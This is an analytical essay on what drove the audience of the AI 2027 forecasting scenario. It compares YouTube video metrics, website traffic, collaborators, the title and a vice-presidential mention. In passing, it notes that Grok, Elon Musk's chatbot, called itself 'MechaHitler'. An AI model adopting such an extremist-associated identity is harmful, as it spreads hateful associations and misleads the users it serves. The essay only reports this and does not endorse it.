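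80,000 Hours announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, an advantage few new channels have. But even if every recipient had watched it once, they would have accounted for less than 6% of the 8.9 million views. Messinger put all traffic from outside YouTube, including links in group chats and on social media, at about 4%, or roughly 356,000 views.

Most of the other views must have come from within YouTube, through recommendations, searches and the channel's own page. Messinger noticed that the click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when YouTube shows it to them, rose over time. Many of the earliest viewers had come from the newsletter, so she concluded that the people YouTube showed the video to later liked it even more. The rate should rise in this way if YouTube's software predicts from the early viewers who else is likely to click, and shows the video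 to those people.

The rising rate doesn't prove this, however. The team was changing the titles and thumbnails during the same weeks, and a better thumbnail would also have raised the rate. The growing view count that YouTube displays next to a video might have raised it too. People click before they watch, so the rate doesn't measure whether later viewers liked the video more. Messinger didn't publish the rate or a breakdown separating recommendations from searches. Even if recommendations did supply most of the audience, that wouldn't explain why YouTube recommended this video so widely.

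### The same team's second video

About three months later, the team released a video about "MechaHitler", the name that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had given itself. The video had the same presenter and a similar style, and cost slightly more, mainly because the team filmed in the San Francisco Bay Area and spent more on props.

| | AI 2027 video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
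| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

Production and presenter therefore can't explain why the first video did so much better than the second. They probably helped both. Even the second video got more than fifty times as many views as the team had considered a good result for the first. Neither video shows how a low-budget version with an unknown presenter would have done.

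It is tempting to put the remaining difference down to the topic, but several other things differed too:

- **Time online.** By Christmas the first video had been out for about 24 weeks and the second for about 11. Per week, the first video's lead shrinks from 3.3 times to about 1.5 times. This is too kind to the second video, because both got most of their views early. Messinger also found that after the second video came out, the older one still had more views on most days.
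- **Novelty.** She thought people were more excited by a new channel's first video. On the other hand, the second video started with subscribers that the first had brought in.
- **The ending.** The first video builds to an emotional climax, and she thought the second "trails off".
- **Sharing.** People shared the first video more. The extra outside traffic comes to about 326,000 views, only about 5% of the gap, though it may also have prompted YouTube to recommend the video to others.
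- **Politics.** Commenters complained that the second video was too hard on Musk, or too soft. One reader also wondered whether YouTube had held it back because of its subject. Messinger thought the evidence on this was mixed.

The second video's 35% looks like a sign that viewers found it more interesting, but this may only reflect its length. The average view lasted 9.3 minutes, almost the same as the first video's 9.4. (One reader put the second video's average at 13.5 minutes, which would require about 600,000 hours of viewing, not 419,000.)

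The second video also had a higher click-through rate, meaning that a larger share of the people who saw its thumbnail clicked on it. It still got far fewer views, so YouTube must have shown it to far fewer people. Most of the gap therefore came from how widely YouTube recommended each video, though the click-through rates don't explain why it recommended the first one more. The first video's lower rate may even be a result of its success, because a video shown to a very wide audience reaches many people who aren't interested.

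Hank Green, a very popular science YouTuber, told his followers to watch the second video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Messinger thought this endorsement brought in some subscribers but noticed no effect on views.

### The story

The best evidence that the scenario itself attracted viewers comes from other people's videos. Mithuna Yoganathan's video and the BBC's both did unusually well for their channels, and Habryka wrote that the second most popular video about the scenario had about 4 million views. These videos differed in presenter, length and budget, but all were about AI 2027. This evidence is limited because people mention successes, and nobody has listed the videos about AI 2027 that failed.

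Lifland told AXRP that the team had hoped for this. He said that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that readers are more likely to finish it. He also said the team was filling a gap, and that it was "kind of crazy that no one else has done this".

Other people had also written detailed scenarios. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten named two earlier writers, L Rudolf L and Josh C, though he considered AI 2027 more detailed and better supported by research. When the AI Futures Project offered its prize for alternative scenarios, it listed three existing ones that would have been good enough to win, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. No audience figures are available for these scenarios, but none became nearly as famous as AI 2027.

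A good story can also go almost unread. People who searched for Chinese coverage of AI 2027 found only one full Chinese translation, credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, and it had 105 views. It had the same plot, but no famous podcast or newspaper publicized it. The machine translation may also have been less fun to read, and Chinese censorship may have limited its readership.

The closest comparison to AI 2027 is Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", which has the same lead author, a similar form and a year in its title. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, Kokotajlo calls it his "most popular blog post", but no view count is available. A story with a year in the title was apparently not enough to reach millions of people in 2021. The 2025 scenario also had an ending, a professional rewrite, a custom website and a coordinated launch, so the comparison can't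 show which of these made the difference.

The public had also changed since 2021, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. By 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying that their companies were a few years away from AI better than humans at everything. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people could easily dismiss such statements as marketing, but that many researchers at the companies believed them. He said he wrote the scenario partly to "wake up the world". Many readers in 2025 had probably heard these claims and wondered what they would mean in practice, and AI 2027 offered a detailed answer.

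### The research behind it

Nobody has published visitor figures for the five research supplements. The nearest available figures are likes on the authors' later technical posts on the AI Futures Project blog. The December 2025 model that replaced two of the supplements had 170, and the January correction of the press coverage had 48. Likes are a poor measure of readership, but these posts probably had thousands of readers at most.

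The research may still have helped the story spread. titotal, who criticised the timelines model, guessed that people took the scenario seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that seemed rigorous. This is plausible even though few people read the supplements. Most of Floyd's viewers, for example, would have had to take his word that the report was thoroughly researched.

### Famous names

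On the AI Futures Project fundraising page, Austin Chen credited much of the success to the team's choice of partners: Alexander for the writing, Habryka for the website and Patel for podcasts. He was approving the project for donations, so he was not neutral.

The AI Futures Project shares Lifland's high opinion of Alexander's rewriting, and says that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". But Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't take credit for most of the writing or publicity, though he hoped his fame would help. Nobody has published the number of visitors who came from his blog. His prose can't have had much direct effect on the video's audience, because Floyd retold the story in his own words, but it may have helped persuade people that the scenario was worth adapting.

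The early audience for Patel's podcast roughly limits how many visitors it could have sent to the site. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that the podcast had 166,000 YouTube viewers when the site had almost a million visitors. If all those viewers had visited the site, they would have made up about a sixth of its visitors. Listeners on podcast apps would raise that share, and the many viewers who never visited would lower it. There is no comparable figure for the New York Times column.

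The scenario's popularity also seems to have led many podcast hosts to invite its authors. A few weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues joked that they had been "invited on something like a million podcasts". But the launch-day interviews can't have been a response to public interest, since the authors arranged them in advance.

Less famous people probably helped too. The reviewers the AI Futures Project thanks by name include Marcus, Mowshowitz, Newman and Greenblatt, who all later discussed the scenario in public. They were likely to write about a major AI forecast anyway, but reviewing this one gave them an early look.

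### The authors' record

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave the project a small donation, thought Kokotajlo's reputation could help the team get attention from the public and policymakers. Kokotajlo had risked losing a large sum to speak freely about OpenAI. Alexander also relied on Kokotajlo's record, opening his launch post with the successful predictions from 2021.

Journalists found Kokotajlo's background useful. One Chinese headline, in translation, read "Former OpenAI Researcher's 76-page Hardcore Simulation", and British and American headlines called Kokotajlo an "AI expert". Editors evidently thought these credentials would interest people, but readers might also have paid attention to the same story by an unknown author.

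AI 2027 also accounts for some of the 2021 post's fame. The magazine Asterisk introduced *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, a review of the old predictions, by describing Kokotajlo as the lead author of the influential newer scenario. AI 2027 can't have become famous because of people who first heard of his record afterward.

### The website

Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone built the site, thought the design and branding had a huge effect on the scenario's reach. He gave Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and the authors 70%. The AI Futures Project put Lightcone's share closer to 15%. The two groups worked together on the site and still disagree this much, so neither estimate can be very precise.

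Habryka's best evidence that the design worked is that many other groups later asked Lightcone for similar websites. Those groups evidently agreed with him, but they had no better way of measuring its effect. Lightcone also built the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which in Habryka's view did not become as prominent as AI 2027, so the designers' skill did not guarantee a similar result.

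The website's design could have made visitors stay longer and send the link to friends, but it can't have attracted the first visitors, because people see a site's design only after they arrive. Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic, put the average visit in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds, far too short to read the scenario. If each of the site's 5 million users in 2025 had made one visit of that length, they would have spent about 230,000 hours there, a sixth of the time people spent watching the 80,000 Hours video. Even with three visits each, the total would be about half the video's.

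### The year in the title

The authors ran a survey to choose the title. Kokotajlo later wrote that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", modeled on the title of his 2021 post, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with the team had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27. Looking back, he thought only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027".

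One critic of the title said the authors had sacrificed their future credibility for short-term attention. A defender thought no other title would have attracted as much notice. Both assumed that the year in the title brought in readers, which nobody can check because the scenario launched only once, under one title. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on dates more than the team anticipated, but that concerns how people understood the scenario rather than how many read it.

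The 80,000 Hours team tested titles for its version of the story, the most popular one, and uses *We're not ready for superintelligence*. That version therefore reached millions of people without a year in its title, though some of the titles tested may have included one. AI 2040 could have been another test of whether a year in the title increases reach, but its audience is unknown.

### Did Vance's mention enlarge the audience?

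No available figures show that Vice President Vance's remark on 21 May 2025 sent large numbers of people to the site. The count of almost a million visitors predates the interview. The total of 5 million for the year doesn't separate people who came because of Vance from those who came because of the videos, and nobody has published monthly or daily numbers.

The AI 2027 site was still busy in October, six months after launch. Similarweb gives only a worldwide rank for ai-2027.com, not a number of visits, but the site ranked between 80,000 Hours, with an estimated 988,000 visits that month, and the research group Epoch AI, with about 410,000. For the ten other websites that Similarweb lists, a better rank always goes with more visits, so AI 2027's total was probably between those two figures. The summer's videos could explain this traffic more easily than a single sentence from May, but the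 estimates don't cover May and can't rule out either explanation.

The available search data doesn't show what drove the reach either. It covers Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety", not for the scenario by name. Searches for both terms rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. The rise came 15 days after the Vance interview and more than a month before the 80,000 Hours video, so it doesn't fit either well. One person suggested that a European Commission consultation on AI rules was responsible, but doubted that this explained the sudden fall.

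Vance's remark probably had little direct effect, because he didn't name the paper and a listener who wanted to read it would first have had to work out which guest he meant. The clip of the remark in the 80,000 Hours video may have had more effect, but nobody has measured whether it kept viewers watching.

Lightcone could probably answer the question about May by publishing the site's daily visitor numbers for the week before and the week after the interview. A Google Trends graph for "AI 2027" over the same period would be a weaker test, but anyone could make one.
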